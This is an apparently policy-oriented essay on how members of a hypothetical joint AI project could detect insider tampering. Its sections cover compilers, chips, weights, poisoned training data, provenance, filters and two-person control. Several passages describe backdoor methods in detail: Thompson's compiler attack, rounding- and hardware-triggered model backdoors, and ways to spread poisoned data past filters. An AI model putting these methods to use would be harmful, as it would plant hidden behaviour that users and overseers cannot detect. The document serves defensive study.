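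Standards are much less useful when governments disagree about facts. If one government lies about a massacre, a rule that gives both accounts equal space favours the liar. Li and colleagues found a version of this problem when they gave four older models state media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. The models' answers were more consistent across languages when they could draw on media from all the claimants than when each language came with only its own country's media. But the answers based on all the claimants' media also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used to measure accuracy. A member whose border claim Wikipedia contradicts could object to that measure too.

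A standard also can't establish whether E's staff caused a tilt on purpose. But it could require the project to correct any tilt above the agreed limit, whatever its cause, so A could get the model fixed without accusing E of anything.

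## Tampering through compilers, firmware and chips

An insider could tamper with the compilers that translate the project's code for its machines, the firmware built into those machines, or the circuits of the chips, and leave all of the project's own code and data clean. Another member's staff can read poisoned documents, filters and rating instructions if they know where to look, but almost nobody examines compilers, firmware or circuits.

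### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs. Reviewers check the source code and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could abuse this trust. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile each new version of it with the previous one. The attack takes four steps:

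1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it also inserts a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once and installs the result as everyone's compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code.

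The source code of both programs is now clean, but recompiling them doesn't help because the installed compiler puts the rules back every time. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a compiler they can't trust, and that similar tampering is harder to detect in the layers closer to the hardware.

This trusting-trust attack is somewhat fragile, because the rules have to keep recognising programs that may change a lot over the years. The best-known real attacks on build tools were simpler. In 2015, tampered copies of Apple's programming tools circulated in China and put malicious code into iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, Russian intelligence put malware on the system that compiled a popular network-management program. The malware swapped in a tampered source file during compilation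 and then restored the clean one. As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the tampered program.

### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed an answer to Thompson in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler K, its source code S and the second compiler T, and let K(S) mean the binary that K produces from S. The test goes like this:

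1. Check that K(S) = K, so that the suspect compiler reproduces itself from its own source code. A compiler with Thompson's rules passes this step.
2. Compile S with the second compiler, which gives K₁ = T(S).
3. Compile S again with the result, which gives K₂ = K₁(S).
4. Compare K₂ with K, bit by bit.

K₁ will differ from K because T translates in its own way and may produce slower code. But both are translations of the same source code, so they should behave the same and produce the same output from S. If K₂ and K match, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies. If K contains Thompson's rules and T doesn't, K₁ and K₂ are clean, and K₂ won't match K.

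Wheeler's test works even if T has backdoors, as long as none of them affects the compilation of S. It suits a joint project because each of the five states could run it at home with a different compiler that it trusts, and all of them should get the same K₂. State E could fool everyone only by getting matching tampering into all five compilers. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used free compiler, and also used it to detect a deliberate trusting-trust attack in a Lisp compiler.

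The test doesn't find a backdoor that is visible in the source code, so someone still has to read the code. It also requires access to the source code and a compiler that gives the same output every time. A failed comparison could have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output.

Reproducible builds extend the same idea to all software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical binary. Volunteers on Debian, a free operating system, have worked on this since 2013 and made the great majority of its packages reproducible. If the five states each compiled the project's training software and compared hashes, they would notice if malware on one state's build server had changed the result. But if they all used the same tampered compiler, they would all get the same tampered binary, so they would also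 need Wheeler's test.

Programmers can also avoid relying on an existing compiler. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, another free system, built its software starting from a program of just 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check byte by byte. They used each tool to build a slightly more capable one, until they had a simple C compiler, then an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. But all these tools ran on an existing operating-system kernel and an ordinary processor, which the developers still had to trust.

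### Who supplies the layers under a training run

A joint model would depend on roughly these layers:

| Layer | What it does in training | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Runs the code that defines and trains the model | PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's JAX (both US, open source) |
| Compiler and mathematical libraries | Turn the model into fast instructions for the chips | Nvidia, Google and AMD (US, partly closed) |
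| Operating system and drivers | Run the server and connect the software to the chips | Linux (open source, worldwide); drivers from the chip companies |
| Firmware | Starts and manages the devices, often out of the operating system's sight | US and Taiwanese companies (mostly closed) |
| Network cards and switches | Carry data and weight updates between machines | Nvidia, which designs many of its network products in Israel, and Broadcom (US) |
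| Accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) | Do the arithmetic | Designs from Nvidia, AMD and Google (US); manufacture by TSMC (Taiwan); memory mostly from South Korea |

American companies dominate most of this list, and Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China matters more for the data-centre buildings because, according to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, it controls most of the industry that makes generators, transformers and other critical components. A state could use its control of these components to delay a training run, but it could hardly use it to give a model a secret loyalty.

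Wheeler's test works only when the tester has the source code. Nvidia keeps the source code for some of its compiler tools and most of its firmware private, so outsiders can't check that the binaries match it. A joint project with enough money could make access to the code a condition of purchase, but it would still have to find people able to read it.

A state may not need the supplier's help to tamper with equipment. Documents from the Snowden leak, published in 2014, describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing backdoors. Member-state insiders who administer the data centres could also install altered software. Altering firmware is harder because modern devices usually reject firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature. An insider would need either the maker's signing key, which the government of the maker's home country is best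 placed to get, or a flaw in the signature check.

### Compilers that switch a backdoor on

Engineers also use compilers to make a trained model run faster on a particular chip. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, describe ImpNet, an attack much like Thompson's. A tampered compiler adds a hidden branch to the model while translating it. The training data and original model are clean, and the compiled model is as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs.

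Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that a compiler no one has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers reorder such sums for speed. In the researchers' tests, this normally changed a model's outputs by less than a millionth, but they built models in which the difference determined whether a trigger worked.

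The tests covered six small image classifiers and three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the backdoor trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked 97% to 100% of the time, while predictions on ordinary images almost never changed. The attack also worked 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. One classifier's backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with a particular combination of compiler and hardware, and about 11% of the time (roughly chance) with every other combination.

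In a joint project, the attacker would be whoever prepares the final weights, and the compiler's supplier could be innocent. Evaluators can counter the attack by testing the exact compiled version that users will get, on the same type of chip. This removes the attack's main advantage, but evaluators still have to find the backdoor, as they would with any ordinary one.

Fine-tuning helped only partly. It cut the success rate from 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three of the classifiers, where chance alone would give 10%, 10% and 1%. Existing tools for mathematically verifying compilers look for logical errors, and this rounding is not a logical error.

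Chen and colleagues also looked for this weakness in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed the model's prediction after compilation, though nobody is known to have planted them. So if State A found such a pattern in the joint model, that would not be good evidence that State E had planted it.

### Backdoors that depend on the chip

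Different chips also add numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the result. In one example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), the right answer is exactly 1, but Nvidia's A100 returns 0.99999994 and its newer H100 returns 0.99999905. The researchers altered three image classifiers so that differences like this changed the model's answer for one chosen image on some chips but not others.

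This worked in about 94% or more of attempts for nearly every pair of the five Nvidia GPU setups tested, except for a pair that gave bit-identical results for one of the models. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. An attacker could also target one type of GPU and have the model behave normally on the other four, with success rates from 64% to 99%.

But each backdoor worked only on particular images, and the attacker had no general trigger to add to any input. The method still worked more than half the time with four chosen images in one model, but became ineffective with more. After a single step of fine-tuning on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked. Running the models at lower numerical precision left about 10% to 25% working, and processing several inputs together had unpredictable effects.

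This attack would probably work poorly against a frontier language model. The operator usually processes many users' requests together, so the rounding depends partly on the other users' requests. State E would also need to know the exact text of an important future request. The result is more useful as a warning about testing, because an evaluation on one kind of chip doesn't guarantee that the model will behave identically on another.

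### Backdoors in the model's design

An insider could also put the backdoor in the code that defines the model's architecture, meaning which calculations it does and in what order. Training changes the weights but not this code. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers erased all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. A joint project that retrained its model with the same code would therefore reproduce this kind of backdoor.

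Unlike weights, the code is readable, but reviewers often miss things. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added component. Suppose State E's staff wrote the architecture and each of the other four states sent one reviewer. If each had an independent 37% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be:

1 − 0.63⁴ = 84%

Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the true figure would be lower. But the definition of a large language model is fairly short and repetitive, and a project could use far more than four reviewers. This makes the architecture one of the easier layers for a joint project to protect.

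*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The researchers changed one to three neurons in small image classifiers so that these neurons responded strongly to a trigger. The model alone still classified images containing the trigger correctly, but a small hidden circuit in the chip detected the neurons' response and changed the answer. The trigger worked 93% to 100% of the time on the tampered chip and at most 0.6% of the time without that chip.

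Two programs that scan models for backdoors never flagged the altered ones, and fine-tuning or pruning them (removing little-used neurons) left the attack's success rate at around 90% or higher. The circuit added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and usually very little to its power use, though the increase reached 3.4% in one design. These figures come from chip-design software, not a manufactured chip. Amgain and colleagues argue that chip tests would be impractical against such a small circuit, but they did not try any.

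The study covered custom chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs. That exclusion is only partly reassuring, because some companies train frontier models on custom chips, such as Google's TPUs. The bigger obstacle is coordination. A state would have to alter a chip design perhaps years before the joint model existed, get those chips into the right data centres, and then have an insider adapt the weights to match. Few governments could do this, though a state with both a leading chip industry and staff in the project could at least attempt it.

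### Changing the weights while the model runs

A project can record the hash of the approved weights and check the weights against it before loading them. But the server copies the weights into memory, where something with enough control over the machine can change them after the check. The American security company Eclypsium called this an "integrity gap" in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

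Eclypsium worked with Nvidia on a demonstration that Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents as a compromise traditional security tools can't see. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two examples in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the researchers remotely changed the weights so that the model gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other companies' hardware has the same problem. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

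Both may be right, because memory protection helps against an outside hacker, but an insider who runs the servers may be able to turn it off. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that attackers can get in through the operating system, firmware, memory controllers and other devices, and that the host machine is the easiest target. Eclypsium sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, though two independent hardware experts endorsed its findings. Two examples also don't show how precisely someone could steer a frontier model, whose weights usually span many chips.

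Cruder changes are easier to make. Osborne (2026) recounts in *AI's hidden attack surface* that University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Anyone using the model would notice such sabotage. Error-correcting memory was supposed to prevent bit-flip attacks, but in August 2026 The Hacker News reported one that defeated it on an Nvidia workstation card and took over the whole computer.

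Confidential computing, which keeps a server's memory encrypted while the server runs, is another proposed defence, but researchers have found that people with physical access to the machine can bypass it. The Hacker News describes DDRop, an attack on Intel's and AMD's versions that uses a device costing less than 200 dollars, placed between the processor and a memory module. In a joint project, the technicians at each data centre have physical access, and they may all work for the host state.

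### Tampering during training

These attacks on running models don't carry over directly to training. Training keeps adjusting the weights, so a change made halfway through may fade. An insider would do better to alter the weights just before the machine saves the final checkpoint. If the project calculated its official hash after that, the hash would match the tampered weights.

An insider may find it easier to change what the model learns from. Eclypsium warns in *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* that a backdoor in the management firmware of Nvidia's DGX servers could control all the software and training data on a server. Tampered firmware or a tampered framework might replace some approved documents with poisoned ones as the machine loads them. The other members could read the entire approved dataset and find nothing wrong.

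Suppose the five-state project trains on 100,000 accelerators in 1,000 groups, and each group processes a different thousandth of the 10 trillion tokens:

10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = 10 billion tokens per group

Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents (420,000 tokens) would make up 0.0042% of one group's share. If 250 documents still suffice at this scale, the attacker would need to tamper with only one group. Hu and colleagues' useful backdoors took 0.1% of all tokens, which would be everything that one group processes. If the attacker replaced all of one group's data, the project's engineers might notice its strange results. But data centres usually install the same firmware on all machines of one type, so the attacker could spread the poison over 100 groups and replace only 1% of what each one processes.

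Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier training run. The attacker would also have to store the poisoned text on the machines or send it to them over a network that other members may monitor. The project could make the attack harder by using separate equipment to record what each machine actually trains on. It could also repeat some training steps on machines from another supplier, though rounding differences between chips make the results harder to compare.

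An insider who can already add documents to the approved data has little reason to take on the harder work of tampering with the equipment. Such tampering makes more sense for a state that supplies or hosts the machines but has few people working on the data. It will also become more attractive if the other members get good at checking the data.

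## Tracing and checking data contributed by member states

Members of a joint project need to know what the data contain and who supplied them before they can check each other's contributions. Two multinational language models, BLOOM and Latam-GPT, give some idea of how much of this information projects record in practice.

### What BLOOM and Latam-GPT recorded

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter model from BigScience, an open research project that began in 2021. According to *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), BigScience had over 1,000 participants from 60 countries and used a French public supercomputer. BLOOM's training data, the ROOTS corpus, came from 498 datasets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

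*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the BigScience team assembled the corpus. About 62% of the text came from sources that participants had chosen and documented, partly at events with local research groups. Each document in this part carries enough information to trace it to its original source. The other 38% came from an existing collection of web pages, which the team filtered with the help of native speakers.

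The team also disclosed that a bug had made one filter remove all computer code except code under the GPL, a family of free-software licences. This was probably harmless, but an insider could add a filter like this deliberately and pass it off as a similar mistake.

Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre (CENIA) coordinates, is closer to a joint project in one respect, because institutions in many countries contributed their own material. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

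The public record of these contributions is thin. A copy of the model card on Hugging Face lists more than 75 institutions and about 297 billion tokens of text. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) puts the number of institutions at about 60. The two figures may count different things, but outsiders can't tell without a list. The model card describes a catalogue of the sources as coming "soon". IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that the data also include private sources and synthetic text, which AI models generated to fill gaps. Euronews (2026) reports funding of only 550,000 dollars, so the delay in documentation is unsurprising.

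If a joint project starts from somebody else's model, even a perfect catalogue of the members' data would leave a large gap, because it would not cover the data that model was originally trained on. The researcher vgaraujov stresses in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that CENIA did not train Latam-GPT from scratch, but started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on the regional text. The American research institute Ai2 has also built on Llama 3.1, and its *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* notes that the size and composition of the original training data are unknown. A joint project could avoid this problem only by paying for the whole of pre-training.

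Developers can document how they processed even a very large dataset. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) released 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, three times as much text as in the five-state project, along with all the software that processed it. But their text comes from web crawls, so they didn't have to track what each government contributed.

### A record for every document

Suppose an archivist in State E contributes a court judgment to the joint model. A full provenance record would follow it from the court's website to the training run:

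| Entry | For the court judgment | What State A can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The web address and the date of the copy | Fetch the page and compare the text |
| Licence | Public record, free to reuse | Check that the project may use it |
| Collector | The archivist's name and digital signature | Ask the archivist about it |
| Filters | Each program's name and version, with hashes of the text before and after | Run the same program and compare the result |
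| Hash | The fingerprint of the final file | Notice any later change |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose recording which model generated any synthetic text. A model can pick up hidden traits from innocent-looking text generated by a closely related model, so text from an earlier version of the joint model deserves particular scrutiny. Forethought suggests extra caution with any data generated partway through training, because an insider could tailor it to the partly trained model.

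### One number for a whole corpus

Each of State E's roughly 1.2 billion documents has its own hash. A Merkle tree reduces all of these hashes to one, called the root. A program joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only the root is left.

Here is a toy version with four files and three-digit hashes. To combine two hashes, multiply the first by 7 and the second by 13, add the results and keep the last three digits. After E submits the files, somebody secretly replaces file 3:

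| | As submitted | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 412 | 412 |
| File 2 | 087 | 087 |
| File 3 | 655 | **918** |
| File 4 | 230 | 230 |
| Files 1 and 2 combined | 015 | 015 |
| Files 3 and 4 combined | 575 | **416** |
| Root | 580 | **513** |

If State A wrote down the root, 580, when E submitted the files, it will notice that the root is now 513. It can then work down the tree to find the swap. The left half's hash is still 015, so the change must be in the right half, where only file 3 has a new hash.

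The tree also lets E prove that a file was in the submission without showing any of the others. To prove this for the original file 3, E reveals the file and two hashes, 230 and 015. A hashes the file to get 655, combines 655 with 230 to get 575, and combines 015 with 575 to get 580. For a submission of 1.2 billion documents, the proof needs at most 31 extra hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

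Anyone could get around the toy rule by finding another file with the same three digits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

The members should exchange roots before training starts, and each should keep its own copy. The others can then detect any later change to E's data, whether E or a technician at the data centre makes it. This also protects E, because if somebody later slips poisoned documents into its share, E can show that they don't match the root it handed over.

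But the tree's root can only reveal changes made after E calculates it. If E's archivist added 250 poisoned documents the day before, the tree includes them and they pass the check. Comparing a document with its source doesn't always help either, because E may control the source website or own the only paper copy.

### The 2025 guidance from the US and its allies

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government departments and defence contractors. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

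It recommends keeping much of the record described above. Organisations should hash their data, have whoever revises the data sign the revision, and keep a signed ledger of changes that people can add to but not edit. If the ledger fails its check at the start of a training run, they should stop and audit the whole database. The stated aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data", which is the assurance members of a joint project want from each other.

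Much of the detail the agencies give is about outsiders. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and change the content there. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Publishing a hash of the original content with each address solves this, because altered content won't match the hash.

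Another attack is to edit Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the edit gets into the copy before anyone reverts it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking the snapshots in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have looked at them. This relies on trusted curators, as the agencies concede, and in a joint project the curators are among the people under suspicion.

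Some of the agencies' other advice also suits this case poorly. They want suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing they know to be compromised. State E would sign whether or not that was true, though a false certificate would be a clear breach if the other states found out. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but this advice predates the finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough in training sets of very different sizes.

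As for filtering out malicious text, they call it "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe precise methods.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose one archive in State E supplies 50 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. State A picks 10,000 at random and has people read them. The chance of coming across at least one poisoned document is:

1 − (1 − 250/50,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%

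At three minutes per document, this check would have taken A 500 hours, and it would miss the poison 19 times out of 20. To have a 95% chance of finding the poison, A would need to read about 600,000 documents, roughly 17 years of work for one person. These figures assume that readers recognise poison when they see it.

Sampling is much better at exposing big lies. If E describes the archive as court judgments but 1% of it is propaganda, a random sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including some. A project should still take samples, because sampling takes little effort and forces contributors to describe their data honestly.

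### Automated filters

An AI model can read all 50 million documents, but false alarms then become the problem. Lamerton and Roger tested a monitor on training conversations. If it did as well on E's archive, which is a generous assumption, it would flag 100 of the 250 poisoned documents and a million harmless ones.

Reviewers need to find only one of the 100 poisoned documents by reading, because they can then search the archive for similar text, which may quickly turn up the others. If they read the flagged documents in random order, they would have an even chance of finding a poisoned one within the first 7,000 or so. Without the filter, they would have to read about 139,000 documents for the same chance.

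Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic. They imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text and never flags anything harmless. Even with this filter, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through can submit 250,000. In their example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, those 250,000 documents make up only 0.00029% of the data.

The argument works for an anonymous attacker on the web, but less well for a member state. If E submitted 250,000 poisoned documents, the filter would catch 249,750 of them, all signed by E. The other members would notice if the project counted rejected documents by contributor. An insider would do better to learn what the filter detects and submit only text that passes.

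The details of the filters are therefore worth protecting. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that no team knows the whole pipeline, though they admit this slows people down and gives a few people a lot of power. This arrangement also conflicts with the members' interest in reading each other's filters to check for political slant.

As a compromise, each state could write its own secret filter and run it on the other states' data. E would know its own filter but not the other four. To stop a state from using its filter to remove opinions it dislikes, the filters could send documents to a joint review instead of deleting them. Each state could also give the others a hash of its filter before training and reveal the filter afterward, so that they could confirm it hadn't changed.

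Members can test whether a filter works by planting documents that it should catch, which Banerjee and Aarne call canaries. In a joint project, the state that plants canaries should first deposit a hash of the list of them, or it may have trouble explaining why it was adding poisoned documents to the data. The project must also remove the canaries before training.

None of this makes filters reliable. Published attacks have passed filters even when the defenders knew exactly what to look for.

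### Comparing one state's data with another's

For web data, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. A joint project could similarly accept a factual claim only if data from at least three of the five states support it. State E could then not plant a false technical rule just by repeating it in its own documents. It would also need help inside two other states' archives.

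But the rule would also throw out local knowledge, which is a major reason to want data from many countries. vgaraujov tested Latam-GPT on questions about Latin American food, geography and traditions. It got 39.5% right, compared with 37.6% for the Llama model it started from and 31.3% for a newer Google model. The gain over Llama is small, but it presumably comes from facts that other collections lack. Disagreement between contributors would be a better reason to check a document than to delete it.

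Members could also search for strings of characters that appear in a few hundred of E's documents and nowhere else, as a rare trigger would. This search would also find the names of E's villages and standard phrases from its tax forms, and it might miss a trigger made of common words.

Testers could make a more direct comparison by training six small models, one on all the data and five that each leave out one state's share. If a slant towards E disappears only when E's data are missing, the cause is probably in E's data. This should work reasonably well for slant, which testers can measure. It is much weaker against backdoors, because testers don't know the trigger and a small model may learn the behaviour far less reliably than a large one, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

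NSA also mentions training several models and letting them vote, so that one poisoned model can't decide the answer. With one model per state, an attacker would have to corrupt three of the five to control the vote. But each model would learn from only a fifth of the data, and the members are pooling their resources to get a better model than any of them could train alone.

### From a behaviour back to its data

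If someone notices that the finished model always recommends the court E prefers, the members will want to know which documents caused this. The simplest method is to search the training data for the wording of the recommendation. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a search engine that lets anyone examine BLOOM's training text while access to the full corpus stays restricted.

Searching fails if the model learned the preference from many documents with different wording. Researchers are working on a more general method, data attribution, which estimates how much a given document contributed to a given answer. For a document z, the quantity of interest is:

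influence of z = loss on the answer without z − loss on the answer with z

A positive result means that z made the answer more likely. Nobody can retrain a frontier model once for every document, so researchers approximate the influence by checking whether training on z moved the weights in a direction that favours the answer.

This definition does not fit backdoors well. If 250 documents train the same behaviour into a model, removing one may change almost nothing, because the other 249 remain. Someone also has to discover the behaviour before anyone can trace it to the data. Banerjee and Aarne list the search for data behind a known behaviour as an open problem, but consider it easier than filtering for every kind of poison, since few behaviours may be bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

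If the search succeeds, the provenance record connects the documents to the person who signed for them, but it doesn't establish intent. E's archivist may have copied the documents from a website in good faith, or somebody may have stolen the archivist's key. The members would still know which of E's other contributions to examine. They could also leave the documents out of the next model, but deleting them from the archive wouldn't change a model already trained on them.

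### Data a state will not show its partners

Some of the most useful data are confidential. A state may hold medical records, sealed court files or newspapers under a restrictive licence, and want the joint model to learn from them without letting four other governments read them. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience, which had no state secrets to protect, could still distribute only 223 of its 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners.

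A Merkle tree helps a little here. State E hands over the root and keeps the documents. The others pick a few hundred documents at random, and E shows them to a small group of vetted inspectors, with proofs that they belong to the tree. E can't prepare clean substitutes because it doesn't know in advance which documents the others will pick. As with any sample, this would expose a false description of the archive but almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents.

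The other states could also send their filters to the state that holds the data. NSA recommends secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor in which a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing it. State A's filter could read E's files inside an enclave and report only how many it flagged. The protection depends on hardware that people with physical access have sometimes broken into.

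The NSA lists federated learning as another way to protect private data. E would train on its documents at home and send the project only the resulting changes to the weights. This is good for secrecy but bad for integrity, because the other members would add those changes to the joint model without being able to examine the documents that produced them.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the most ambitious option, let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built a system to prove that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared training procedure and a dataset whose root the trainer had published. It can also enforce quotas, such as a limit on how much data comes from one source, without revealing which documents the trainer used.

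Producing the proof took about 17 to 31 seconds per training step, and checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. But Akgül and colleagues trained only a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model. Pre-training a frontier model changes all of its weights over trillions of tokens, and proofs of this kind are still far from able to cover that.

Even a proof that took little compute could only establish statements that someone can write as a program. It is easy to write a program that checks whether at most a fifth of the documents carry E's label, although E chose the labels. Nobody has a program that can recognise every kind of poison, so E could not prove that none of the documents is poisoned. E could in principle prove that all of its hidden documents passed an agreed filter, but this would not rule out poison that the filter misses, and E would have had every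 chance to study the filter.

Members could also keep the hidden data out of the joint model. Brookings describes Latam-GPT as a shared base that countries can adapt to their own needs, for example with Argentine legal documents or Colombian health records. State E could likewise fine-tune its own copy of the joint model on its confidential files. The other members would lose any benefit of training on those files, but any poison in the files would reach only E's users.

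## Two-person control and separation of duties

Two-person control requires two authorised people for a sensitive action, such as adding a document or changing a filter. This stops one person from acting alone, whereas a provenance record can only show who made the change. In a joint project, the two people should come from different states, because two colleagues from the same state may have the same orders. Separation of duties divides a whole process so that no one person or group can complete it.

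### Cheques, missiles and keys

Accountants have long separated duties to prevent fraud. The employee who approves a payment shouldn't also send the money or check the bank statement. The US military applied two-person control to nuclear weapons. Launching a Minuteman missile took two officers turning keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The military's rule also requires each of the two to be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, so a second person who can't follow what the first is doing doesn't satisfy it.

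In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to split a secret key among several people so that a large enough group can rebuild it but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Current security standards include both rules. NIST's catalogue of controls for US government systems suggests rotating the people who give second approvals, to make collusion harder. It also warns about requiring a second approval where safety depends on an immediate response. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, grants its highest source-code level only to projects where two trusted people review every change.

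### Who does what in the five-state project

A change to the joint model goes through four steps. Somebody proposes it, somebody approves it, somebody puts it into effect, and somebody verifies that the version in effect is the one the approver saw. Reward settings are the instructions and programs that score the model's answers during post-training. The five states could divide the work as follows:

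| Change | Propose | Approve | Run | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | E's archivist submits court judgments | A's engineers filter and sample them | B's engineers load them into the dataset | C's staff compare the dataset's hash with the approved one |
| Code | A's engineers write a new filter | B's engineers review it | C's engineers compile and install it | D's engineers compile the same source code and compare the results |
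| Reward settings | B's researchers change how answers are scored | C's researchers try the new scoring on sample answers | D's researchers start the training | E's researchers check that the settings in use are the approved ones |
| Weights | C's researchers nominate a checkpoint for release | D's evaluators test it | E's technicians copy it to the servers | A's technicians check the hash of the copy |

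Each change is proposed, approved, carried out and verified, and no state handles two consecutive steps. If one state both proposed and approved a change, its insider would need nobody else's consent. If one state both approved and carried out a change, it could approve one version and install another. If one state both carried out and verified a change, it could install a version that was never approved and hide the substitution.

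A fixed rota is easy to exploit, though. Suppose E has one secret ally. If the project draws the approver at random from the other four states, the ally is chosen a quarter of the time, and E can keep submitting changes until that happens. Requiring approvals from two different states prevents this, because the ally can give only one. Random selection also stops A, which has a dispute with E, from judging everything E submits.

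Nationality is an imperfect guide to loyalty, since any state can recruit another state's staff. Dividing duties by nationality would also be hard under Forethought's plan, because an American company would probably do most of the work. The other members would have to place their own reviewers inside that company, and those reviewers would need to understand its code.

### Software that enforces the rules

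Common code repository software can already block a change until a designated person approves it. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* recommends this control for a model's system prompt, along with approval by several people for any edit to the model's written principles. Many employees should be able to read those principles, but only one team should be able to change them. A joint project would also require that the approver come from a different state from the author, and that the approval lapse if the author edits the change afterwards.

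Code review can't prevent tampering if engineers can run unreviewed code. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg checks that programs running in its data centres come from reviewed code. In a joint project, a build server would compile and sign only reviewed code, and the training machines would run only programs with a valid signature. The machines should require signatures from two states' build servers, since a server that has been tampered with could turn clean source code into a malicious program.

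The project also needs a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. The usual method is to store with each entry a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If each state saves the latest hash every day, an insider who rewrites last month's log will produce hashes that don't match the other states' copies. This check can't detect entries that were already false when the machine first wrote them.

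Signed checkpoints protect against somebody swapping the real weights for those of a poisoned model. At the end of each stage, staff from several states would sign the checkpoint's hash, and the next stage's software would refuse to load weights without those signatures. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against swaps. They would also like to store a full record of every training step, but expect the storage to be a major bottleneck. Suppose the joint model has a trillion parameters, each snapshot takes 16 bytes per parameter, and each step processes 50 million tokens. The 10 trillion tokens then take 200,000 steps:

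200,000 × 16 terabytes = 3.2 million terabytes

Hashes of all those snapshots would fit in 6.4 megabytes, but a hash can't show whether honest training produced the weights it identifies.

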